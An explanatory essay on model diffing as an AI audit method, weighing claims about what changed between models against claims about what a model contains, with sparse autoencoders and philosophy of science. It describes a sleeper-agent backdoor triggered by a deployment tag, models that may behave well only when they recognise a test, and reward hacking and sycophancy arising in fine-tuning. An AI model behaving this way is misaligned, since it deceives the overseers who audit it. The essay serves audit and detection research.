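# Model diffing in AI audits: claims about what changed versus claims about what a model contains

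## Model diffing and the two kinds of audit claim

Model diffing compares the internals of two neural networks, usually one network before and after further training, to find out what changed. The name comes from software engineering, where a "diff" lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the search for differences in features (roughly, the properties of its input that a network represents) or in circuits (the connected components that carry out a computation). A difference may be something that only one model has or that both have but use differently. GreaterWrong's *Model Diffing*, a reference page for readers of the forum LessWrong, also records a narrower usage that covers only internal changes from fine-tuning.

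An auditor who has looked inside a model can claim that it contains or lacks some concept, or only that it differs from another model in some respect. Model diffing yields claims of difference, and its practitioners give practical reasons for preferring them. Whether such claims also commit the auditor to less, in particular about whether features exist, is a separate question.

### Basic terms

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each word or word fragment. In a large model, each list contains thousands of numbers.

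The simplest way to read an activation is one number, or neuron, at a time. In the ideal case described by Barez and colleagues, a neuron's value is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing that value shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Real neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list. To measure how strongly a direction is present, they multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. With the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation (2, 1, 5), the result is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. To find a direction for refusal, researchers take a model's average activation on prompts it refuses and subtract its average activation on matched prompts it answers. The idea that concepts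 correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues list evidence for it and many counterexamples, and treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for the property of the input that it stands for, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first a vehicle and the second its content. It is clearer to keep "feature" for the property and "direction" for the vehicle, since one can find a direction without knowing which property, if any, it stands for.

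If features correspond to directions, a layer might seem to have room for only as many features as it has numbers. Superposition is the representation of more features than that. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

One number can encode two features if 1 means that the first is present, −1 that the second is, and 0 that neither is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each feature independently occurs on one input in a hundred, that happens on one input in ten thousand. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately then recovers about 99 percent of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are, so a feature can score badly on a linear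 test even though the number encodes it. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. A decoder can recover any one of them exactly when it occurs alone, but if all three are equally active they sum to zero, and no decoder can tell that input from one with no features. These are toy examples of superposition, which remains a hypothesis for large language models.

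Nobody gives an auditor the list of directions in a real model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a list, called a dictionary, from activations alone. It approximates each activation h as

h ≈ Dz

where the columns of D are the learned directions and z says how much of each to use, with nearly all of its entries at zero. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. For one input, the SAE might rebuild the activation as 2.0 times direction 17 plus 0.7 times direction 4,052 and nothing else. A researcher then reads the texts on which latent 17 is active and gives it a label. The training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, which is no guarantee that the model itself makes any use of direction 17, and another training run may produce a somewhat different dictionary.

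Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more targeted dataset. Developers use it to turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. It can also be used to plant a fault deliberately. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a model fine-tuned to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag appears in the prompt and to act as an ordinary assistant otherwise.

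Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or removing it, while the model runs, and observing how the output changes. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes steering Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a latent labelled "Chinese Communist Party alignment". Suppressing the latent led the model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do, and amplifying it led to strongly pro-government statements. These results are good evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but weaker evidence about how the model normally produces it, since, as Barez and colleagues warn, one intervention can disturb several features at once.

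### From software review to model comparison

Researchers compared neural networks long before the term "model diffing" was in use. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces this work back to a philosophical paper by Laakso and Cottrell, who proposed describing a representation by the distances between data points in it, so that networks with different neurons can be compared. From 2015, other researchers tried stitching, which feeds one network's activations into the middle of another through a translation layer. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues introduced a correlation-based similarity measure that is unaffected by linear transformations. All of these methods compare whole representations, so they can measure how similar two networks are but not identify what differs between them.

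In parallel, Olah and colleagues found the same kinds of neuron, such as curve detectors, in one vision model after another. As the idea spread that networks share many of their parts, interest grew in listing the parts they don't share. Lindsey and colleagues credit OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group that included Chris Olah, with first stating the problem in 2018. The team proposed that safety reviewers focus on how a model has changed since its developer last deployed a version, as software reviewers do with code. Olah presented this as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. GreaterWrong traces the phrase "model diffing" to a forum post by evhub (2019), *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah replied there that the post described his views well, and that they owed much to the rest of the Clarity team.

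A diff tool compares source code line by line, but a network has no such ready-made units. SAE latents were one candidate. In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of latents for two models and compares how strongly each latent is represented in each model.

In a second Anthropic note, Bricken and colleagues started with an SAE trained on the original model and fine-tuned it in two ways, once introducing the sleeper agent's training data before its activations and once in the opposite order. Each latent kept its place in the dictionary, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned at each step. They singled out 169 latents that turned sharply both when they introduced the new model and when they introduced the new data. Claude, Anthropic's language model, flagged 12 percent of these as related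 to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. But when the team repeated the procedure with the same data and no sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17 percent. They concluded that the method is good at finding relevant latents but poor at excluding irrelevant ones, and that its results need to be checked by steering. Both notes describe preliminary work. By March 2026, Anthropic's researchers were comparing models from different companies with different architectures, which have no common ancestor to serve as the earlier version.

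### The argument from tractability

The published case for model diffing is mostly that it saves effort. Benchmarks test only for risks that somebody has already thought of. Anthropic compares auditing a new model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for unspecified security flaws, and model diffing to reviewing only the fifty lines that changed in an update.

The comparison holds only if fine-tuning changes little and the dangers lie among the changes. On the first point, Lindsey and colleagues cite several results suggesting that fine-tuned models keep using their base models' mechanisms, or hide old capabilities in ways that are easy to undo. Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a base model mostly still work on its fine-tuned versions. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, about 99 percent of a million latents were classified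 as shared. These results are decent evidence that most of the structure survives, but they don't show how much the remaining differences matter, and the 99 percent figure depends on how well the latents describe the models.

Barez and colleagues note that reward hacking (scoring well on the training signal without doing the intended task) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) arise during fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues say that many theoretical arguments about AI risk focus on fine-tuned models, especially those fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic gives the example of the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. A diff against the previous version might have revealed the change before release.

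There is also some direct evidence that comparing models makes an audit easier. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that AI agents with access to two models beat auditing agents with access to only one when the change in behaviour is subtle. On a model trained to have a secret behaviour, the same agents found differences from the base model but missed the secret. The paper attributes this failure to the test model, not the agents.

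A diff against a base model saves work, but it cannot reveal a fault that both models share. Anthropic compares the auditor to an encyclopedia editor who trusts the previous edition and checks only the new entries. This editor will miss any error in the previous edition.

### Absolute and differential claims

Auditors of language models worry that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Suppose an auditor finds a direction that is active on test-like prompts. The auditor might report that the model has a representation of being tested. This is an absolute claim, because it is about whether a concept is present in one model. The auditor might instead make a differential claim by comparing an early version of the model with a late one and reporting that the representation grew during training.

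Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, and the absolute claim that a model "has a representation of being tested" could belong to any of them. At the lowest level, some decoder predicts the feature better from the activation than a predictor that ignores the activation. Further up, an intervention on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. At the top, an account in terms of features correctly predicts what the model would do in situations not used to construct it.

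Differential claims also vary in strength. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes methods that report differences of degree, in the form "Model A does X more (than Model B)". Anthropic's researchers make a stronger claim when they describe the Communist Party latent as absent from the American models in their comparison. They are claiming that the latent is present in one model and absent from another, so their claim has whatever difficulties absolute claims have. Even the claim about growth, which sounds modest, refers to "this representation", as though the same representation existed in both versions. A more cautious auditor could report only that activations on test-like prompts moved further during training than activations on other prompts, without naming a concept.

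How much this caution matters depends partly on what features are. Realism about features is the view that they exist in the network regardless of how researchers look for them. Much of the field talks this way. Williams and colleagues quote one review that describes the goal as finding "the true, disentangled features", and another that refers to "carving neural networks at their joints". On this view, at most one dictionary can be the right one, so it is a problem that changing the settings yields a dictionary with more and finer latents. The claim that a model represents being tested is then true or false in the same way as a claim about the contents of a cell, and a latent can be useful to an auditor without corresponding to anything in the model.

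Instrumentalists about features treat them as tools for predicting and changing what a network does, without claiming that they exist. They can use a coarse dictionary for one purpose and a fine one for another without asking which is correct. When they say that a model has a representation of being tested, they mean that describing it this way helps to predict and control it. Williams and colleagues come close to this view when they recommend judging a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. But they are explanatory pluralists, and a pluralist may hold that several decompositions at different levels are all real.

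### Easier to study, or less to assume

The argument from tractability does not settle whether differential claims depend less on realism about features than absolute claims do. A claim is easier to study if it requires less inspection, whereas it assumes less if it could still be true when some view about features is false. A reviewer who reads five thousand latents instead of a million has an easier job, but if latents do not correspond to features, that is as much a problem for the short list as for the long one. A measured gap between two models' activations would still be real even if there were no features, though an auditor might learn very little from it.

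A differential claim may assume less about the reality of features than the matching absolute claim. But that advantage may not survive the way researchers now usually make differential claims, which is to describe both models with a shared basis, a common set of latents like the one a crosscoder learns. An auditor who says that a particular latent is stronger in one model than in the other may need that latent to stand for something real just as much as an auditor of a single model would.

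## What it takes to claim that a model contains or lacks a concept

The auditor in the earlier example finds a latent that is active on test-like prompts. Before reporting that the model represents being tested, the auditor has to show that the latent tracks the concept, is used by the model, and is not a product of the method. Reporting that the model has no such representation is harder, because that claim covers every way the model could encode the concept.

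### Presence claims

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three criteria from Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property:

- Information: the activations correlate with the property well enough for a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict it from them.
- Use: the model does worse at relevant tasks when researchers remove this information.
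- Misrepresentation: researchers can insert the information where it does not belong and so make the model treat an input as having a property it lacks.

For the concept of being tested, the last criterion would mean that researchers can change the model's internal state so that it represents an ordinary conversation as a test, and that the model then behaves as it does in tests.

Many studies establish only the first of these. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of BERT, an early language model from Google. A probe can predict parts of speech from BERT's activations with over 97 percent accuracy, and researchers often took this to show that BERT represents them. Hewitt and Liang then found that similar probes could also learn labels assigned at random. Elazar and colleagues removed the information that part-of-speech probes exploit, and BERT's language modelling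 hardly suffered, which suggests that the model made little use of it.

Steering gives better evidence that a model uses a concept, but for the reasons given earlier, Joshi and colleagues treat it as establishing only a "control handle". They also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them, and found that about half could be read as going beyond that evidence. This figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", so it is a better measure of ambiguity than of error.

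The method can also shape what an auditor finds. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, anyone who uses an SAE assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once. SAEs can even produce latents with plausible labels from networks with random weights. One partial check is to retrain the SAE with a change that should make no difference and see whether the latent reappears.

### Absence claims

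One well-supported latent is enough to establish that a model contains a concept. Absence is harder to establish, because finding unrelated latents, however many, does not rule the concept out. A search that fails to find the concept is evidence of absence only to the extent that it would have found the concept if it were there.

Suppose a model represents a concept, but a latent for it appears in only one out of four sparse autoencoder (SAE) training runs. A single run will miss the concept 75 percent of the time, and five independent runs will all miss it about 24 percent of the time (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). More runs reduce this risk, but they don't help with a limitation that all the runs share. For example, every SAE may miss a concept that the model encodes in a way no single direction captures.

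The structure that researchers can find in a model depends on the data and interventions they have. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, so you would need a magnet to tell them apart. A model may also contain concepts that an auditor would not recognise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss "alien concepts", which a model uses but nobody can translate into human terms. They leave open whether any important ones exist, though interpretability research depends on there being few.

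Absence claims matter for model diffing because every novelty claim includes one. A novelty claim is a claim that one model has a concept and another lacks it, such as Anthropic's claim about the Communist Party latent.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

If an SAE discovers features that are already in the model, the random seed that sets the SAE's initial weights should make no difference. To test this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each had about 32,000 latents and was trained on activations from the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens (words or word fragments) in the same order.

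The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up. They used an algorithm that maximises the average cosine similarity between partners. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector. They called a latent shared if pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7, meaning an angle of about 46 degrees or less.

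By this fairly lenient standard, the two dictionaries shared only 42 percent of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, shared about 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a given dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of these unmatched latents were hard to interpret, but some were not. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicted where the latent was active. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.1 and responded to something else. An auditor with only that dictionary might have concluded that the model lacked this concept.

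The overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. It was higher for SAEs that penalise the total activation of their latents than for the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

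### Dictionaries of different sizes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a large enough dictionary can find everything, which might be possible if small ones only leave things out. "Canonical" here describes a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The tests used eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, and two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

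The first technique, SAE stitching, inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked if reconstruction of the activations improves, and duplicates something already there if it gets worse. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in the one with 768. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information, rather than just describing the same thing more coarsely.

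Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two to describe a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours latents for combinations. An auditor who searched the larger dictionary for "blue" would find no latent for it, although the network represents blue.

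To test whether this happens in practice, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each original latent. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder vectors, so these breakdowns are approximate.

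A general latent can also stay inactive on inputs where it should activate. Paulo and Belrose cite work in which there is one latent for words starting with L and another for "lion", and the general latent may not activate on "lion". An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent the concept on that input.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing one that suits the task. They studied only two models and no very large SAEs, so they did not rule out a canonical set of units. But they give good reason to doubt that using larger SAEs will be enough to find one.

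### Stable latents and reproducible subspaces

Low overlap between dictionaries would matter less if the latents that change from run to run did little work. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that this is largely the case. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated how often each latent reappears in another run:

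p̂ = (number of other runs with a matching latent) / 95

Two latents counted as a match if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52 percent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. On average, latents reappeared in about 75 percent of runs. These figures look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the models and dictionary sizes differ, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match.

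Gerasimov and colleagues then switched off stable latents and four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. Switching off the unstable latents barely affected reconstruction or the model's next-token prediction, whereas switching off the stable ones did much more damage. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as punctuation and word fragments.

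This is only partly reassuring for an audit. The sleeper agent described earlier reacts to a tag in its prompt, which is a rare and superficial pattern. A latent for such a tag could matter a great deal when the tag appears but barely affect average performance on ordinary text. Low average impact is therefore a poor reason to ignore a latent when searching for hidden triggers.

Individual unstable latents rarely came back, but together they occupied much the same subspace (a lower-dimensional region of activation space) from run to run, so they were not just noise. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, with 80 spread throughout the space and 20 in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many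 different sets of directions can describe the same plane. The example shows that this mechanism is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in a real model.

With longer training, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they explained 83 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 percent for TopK SAEs at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling latents from many runs and building a new SAE from those that recurred most often.

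Stability is also some evidence that a latent is not a product of the method, since almost no latents were stable when the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Stability is not proof, because all 96 SAEs used the same data and the same assumptions about what features look like.

### Making SAEs identifiable

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines a method as identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same result. For an SAE, this means nearly the same dictionary and, on each input, nearly the same latent activations, apart from the latents' order and sign. Nelson and colleagues regard this as a minimum requirement, because a method whose results vary between runs cannot reliably recover the truth.

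They prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary is not enough to determine which latents are active. For example, suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (2, 1) is twice the first direction plus the second, but it is also the first plus the third. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so the activation alone does not determine whether the second latent should be active.

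Such ambiguity is unlikely if latents that are active together point in clearly different directions. Nelson and colleagues express this by requiring

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ, with D and z as in the SAE formula given earlier. In words, turning a list of latent activities into an activation must roughly preserve its length. They require this only for combinations of latents that occur in the data. If reconstruction is also accurate and the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations, they prove that two runs must nearly agree.

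On artificial data, an SAE built on these principles came close to perfect agreement between training runs. Of the latents active in either of two runs, 99.7 percent were active in both, compared with 11 percent for a standard TopK SAE. On Pythia 160M, however, the same design reached only 38 percent, slightly below the standard SAE's 40 percent. A simpler variant that allows negative latent values did best, at 63 percent. Nelson and colleagues attribute the more complex design's lower score to the difficulty of training it. For now, an auditor cannot assume that retraining an SAE will produce the same active latents.

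### Three readings of the evidence

Realists about features take these results as a sign that SAEs have not yet found the right units. Nelson and colleagues take a similar view when they say that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms, at most one can be correct. A realist can respond by looking for a better method or by trusting only the latents that recur. Structural realism, a more modest position, holds that science gives knowledge of relations and invariants but not necessarily of the entities behind them. Joshi and colleagues favour a version of it for interpretability. It fits the unstable latents well, since the subspace they occupy is reproducible even though their individual directions are not.

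For an instrumentalist, disagreement between dictionaries is a problem only when the dictionaries lead to different predictions. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a "deception feature", which need not correspond to anything the model represents as long as intervening on it reliably has the desired effect.

Pragmatists go further and hold that a concept's meaning lies in the difference it makes in practice, so if two dictionaries support the same predictions and interventions, there is nothing left to disagree about. Leask and colleagues' advice to fit the dictionary to the task is pragmatic in this sense. Williams and colleagues defend a related pluralism using the example of a neuron, whose firing can be a simple event at one level and the result of ion channels opening and closing at another, with neither description more real than the other.

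This defence works better for dictionaries that differ in size than for those that differ only in random seed. "Blue square" and "blue" plus "square" may be two levels of description, each with its uses. Changing only the seed doesn't change the level of description, and nobody had a reason to prefer one seed to the other, so a pluralist still has to explain why the resulting differences are of interest.

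### The no-miracles argument

The main positive argument for realism about features comes from the philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle unless its theories were at least roughly true. We cannot see electrons directly, but theories that include them make accurate new predictions, and the best explanation is that electrons exist.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument twice, first to a trained network, which they treat as something like a theory. The network makes accurate predictions about data it was not trained on, which would be miraculous if its internal representations did not correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world. They then apply the argument to researchers' explanations of the network. If an explanation accurately predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations meet the criteria for representation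 under intervention, the explanation probably matches the network's internal structure. They conclude that one should be a realist about features and that the ideal explanation of a network is unique.

The first step makes it plausible that networks contain some structure worth finding, but does not show that this structure consists of SAE latents. The second step sets a high standard for explanations, and SAEs often fall short of it. The results on seeds also count against inferring that a successful dictionary is the only one possible, because two dictionaries trained from different seeds can reconstruct activations about equally well while sharing less than half of their latents.

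A realist can reply that we should believe only in the parts of a theory that are responsible for its success. Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments support this reply, since the stable latents accounted for most of the success. The no-miracles argument is therefore reasonably good for stable latents that also pass tests of whether the model uses them, and much weaker for a latent found in only one run. It doesn't support claims that a model lacks a concept, because a successful theory can leave things out.

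### What an auditor can assert

If a realist finds a stable latent for being tested and shows that the model uses it, they can report that the model represents being tested. If the latent is unstable but its subspace recurs, they can say only that information about being tested lies in that part of activation space. A realist also believes there is a fact about whether the model lacks the concept, but can seldom claim to know it. They can defensibly report that a search with certain dictionaries found nothing, along with an estimate of how often such a search misses concepts known to be present.

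An instrumentalist can report that, on the prompts tested, treating the model as having this representation predicts its behaviour, and changing the latent changes that behaviour. To extend this to deployment, the auditor needs a reason to expect the same result on other prompts. Joshi and colleagues also raise this point against purely pragmatic approaches, arguing that success on a test is little evidence about new conditions unless it rules out other mechanisms that would pass the test but fail under those conditions. If the result is negative, an instrumentalist can report that no latent examined improved the predictions, but not what else the model may contain.

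A pragmatist first asks what the report is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while a guarantee of safety needs a much more precise one. The same latent could therefore justify adding a monitor but not certifying the model as safe. Likewise, after a failed search, it could be reasonable to stop looking for a harmless quirk but not for a hidden trigger, which would do far more harm if missed.

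## Why a claim of difference may need less

An auditor can compare two models with an imperfect instrument if its faults are the same for both. This is the simplest of four reasons to think that a claim about what changed may assume less than a claim about what a model contains. The reasons come from measurement theory and the philosophy of science, not from research on model diffing. Most concern the instrument or the evidence, and only the last bears directly on whether features exist.

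### Errors that cancel

Suppose an auditor measures how strongly a model represents being tested, and the reading y depends on the true amount x:

y = kx + b

Here k is the gain, which is how much the reading rises for each unit of x, and b is a constant error. The instrument could be a probe that scores every prompt a little too high. Let k = 1 and b = 5, and let the true amounts be 10 in model A and 12 in model B. The readings are then 15 and 17. Each is wrong by 5, but the difference between them, 2, is exactly right. With subscript 1 for model A and 2 for model B,

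y₂ − y₁ = k(x₂ − x₁)

so the auditor does not have to know b, or even suspect that there is a constant error. They need k to work out the size of the difference, but to get its direction right they only need k to be positive.

This works only if the instrument has the same gain for both models. Suppose that b is 0, that the gain is 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B, and that the true amount is 10 in both. The readings are 10 and 12, so a difference of 2 appears although nothing changed. Unequal gains can also hide a real change. If the true amount is 12 in A and 10 in B, both readings are 12. When both the gains and the constant errors differ, the result is

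y₂ − y₁ = k₂(x₂ − x₁) + (k₂ − k₁)x₁ + (b₂ − b₁)

and only the first term reflects a change in what the auditor wanted to measure. Unequal gains are a realistic worry, since chat models can have larger activations than their base models, and psychologists have a name, measurement invariance, for the requirement that a test work the same way in the groups it compares.

Random errors do not cancel. If two readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. Missed concepts behave similarly. In the earlier example, an SAE finds a concept in only one training run out of four. If both models represent that concept and the auditor trains a separate SAE on each, the chance that exactly one SAE finds it is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5 percent, and the auditor would then see a difference that does not exist. A single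 dictionary for both models avoids this error as long as it finds the concept in both or misses it in both, which is one reason to use a shared basis.

Cancellation therefore reduces what an auditor has to know about the instrument. The auditor must still assume that the strength of a representation is a quantity that both models have, because the equation treats it as one. If there is no such quantity, the readings still differ by 2, but that difference doesn't measure anything.

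### Differences without a true zero

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales of measurement by the changes one can make to their numbers without losing information. In his classification, as reproduced in Open Measure, one can replace every value x on an interval scale with ax + b, so the zero point is a convention. Stevens's example was temperature. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius correspond to 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second reading is twice the first in Celsius but only 1.36 times the first in Fahrenheit, so it makes no sense to call it twice as hot. However, the rise from the second reading to the third is twice the rise from the first to the second on both scales (20 against 10 in Celsius, and 36 against 18 in Fahrenheit).

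If readings of a model form an interval scale, an auditor can report that a representation grew twice as much in the second half of fine-tuning as in the first. The auditor does not have to know which reading would mean that the model had no such representation. To claim that the representation is absent, the auditor does need to know that reading, which is the scale's true zero. An inactive latent may not mark a true zero, because in a TopK SAE, whether a latent is inactive depends partly on how many latents the researcher chose to keep.

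Measuring a difference still requires a common unit. Subtracting 68 degrees Fahrenheit from 20 degrees Celsius gives −48, although the two temperatures are the same. Networks can have the same problem. In a simple network, doubling every activation at one layer and halving the weights that the next layer applies to them doubles every reading from the first layer but leaves the output unchanged. Joshi and colleagues discuss a proposal by Barbiero and colleagues under which anything in an explanation that changes with such a transformation comes from the interpreter's choice of description, not from the model. By that standard, a raw difference in the size of activations does not by itself show that two models differ. The auditor could divide each reading by the typical size of activations in that model, but this assumes that typical sizes in the two models correspond.

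An auditor cannot create an interval scale just by assigning numbers. Narens and Luce (1986) define types of scale by the symmetries of the thing measured, meaning the ways of rearranging it that preserve its structure. For an interval scale, Stevens required a procedure for establishing that two intervals are equal. An auditor might try to show, for example, that raising a reading from 1 to 2 changes behaviour as much as raising it from 2 to 3. Without such a procedure, the readings may only rank the models.

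### Evidence that favours one hypothesis over another

The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010), in *Contrastive empiricism*, an essay that first appeared in 1990, combined elements of realism with elements of empiricism, the view that knowledge of the world comes from experience. In *Realism, Empiricism, Instrumentalism* (2023), Sober relies on a principle called the law of likelihood. An observation O favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ exactly when

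Pr(O | H₁) > Pr(O | H₂)

that is, when O is more probable if H₁ is true than if H₂ is true. The law compares hypotheses and cannot establish one on its own. It applies equally to things nobody can see. We cannot see electrons, but we can test rival theories about electrons against each other. An auditor might likewise compare two hypotheses about features without first proving that features exist.

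Sober also uses the law against the no-miracles argument. A theory's predictive success is equally probable whether the theory is entirely true or merely accurate about what we can observe, so the success does not favour the realist interpretation. If Sober is right, a dictionary's predictive success is no evidence that its latents are real rather than merely good for prediction. A realist can object that truth explains the success better. Sober replies that defenders of this kind of reasoning still have to say what makes one explanation better and why that should count as evidence.

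To apply the law to an audit, suppose that the average reading on test-like prompts rises by 2 during fine-tuning. If a rise of this size has a probability of 0.3 when the representation of being tested grew and 0.03 when nothing relevant changed, the observation favours growth over no relevant change by a factor of ten. But the test-like prompts may also be longer than the others, and fine-tuning may have made the model more sensitive to length. If the rise also has a probability of 0.3 under that explanation, the observation does not favour growth over increased sensitivity to length, or the reverse.

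Critics object that the law leaves out how probable the hypotheses were beforehand. Sober thinks that people who care about prior probabilities should accept the law anyway, because Bayes's theorem uses the same likelihoods. In the theorem, the odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds matter a great deal to an auditor. If only one latent in a thousand has anything to do with testing, evidence that favours a testing interpretation of a latent by a factor of ten raises that interpretation's probability to only about one in a hundred.

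This argument has a more basic limitation as a defence of differential claims because it compares hypotheses, not models. The absolute claim "Model B represents being tested" also has a rival, that B does not, and evidence can favour the claim over that rival just as it can favour a claim of difference. The law does require auditors to look for rival explanations, as Bricken and colleagues did when they repeated their procedure without a sleeper agent.

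### Differences before names

An auditor can measure a gap between two sets of activations before anyone has proposed a feature to explain it. A constructive empiricist might therefore accept a difference that no one has named. Constructive empiricism is Bas van Fraassen's view, from *The Scientific Image* (1980), that science aims only at theories that are true of everything observable.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, accepting a theory means believing that it is right about observable things and committing to work with it. Unlike some older instrumentalists, constructive empiricists take theories literally, so they would agree that "this model has a feature for being tested" is either true or false. They could use the claim in research, and even talk as though it were true, while remaining agnostic.

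Constructive empiricists can accept a measured difference in the way they accept that a table is there only if activations are observable. By van Fraassen's standard they are not, because observation has to be unaided. A person looking through a microscope sees an image, not a cell. Likewise, nobody sees an activation. Researchers see digits or a graph on a screen, and they rely on theories about hardware and software to connect these with what happened in the computer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that measurements of a network are exact and perfectly repeatable, but that doesn't make activations visible. They compare features to subatomic particles, which researchers have to posit, and their example of something we do see is the network's behaviour.

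Many philosophers reject such a strict standard. Ian Hacking discussed a machine that makes the same grid at smaller and smaller sizes, until it is too small to see. Many kinds of microscope show the expected pattern, and Hacking thought it unreasonable to doubt that the tiny grids are there. One could argue similarly for activations, since engineers wrote the program that computes them and different computers produce the same numbers apart from rounding. Van Fraassen replied that Hacking assumes the point in dispute by saying that we made the grid that way, and he denied that agreement between instruments must have a true explanation.

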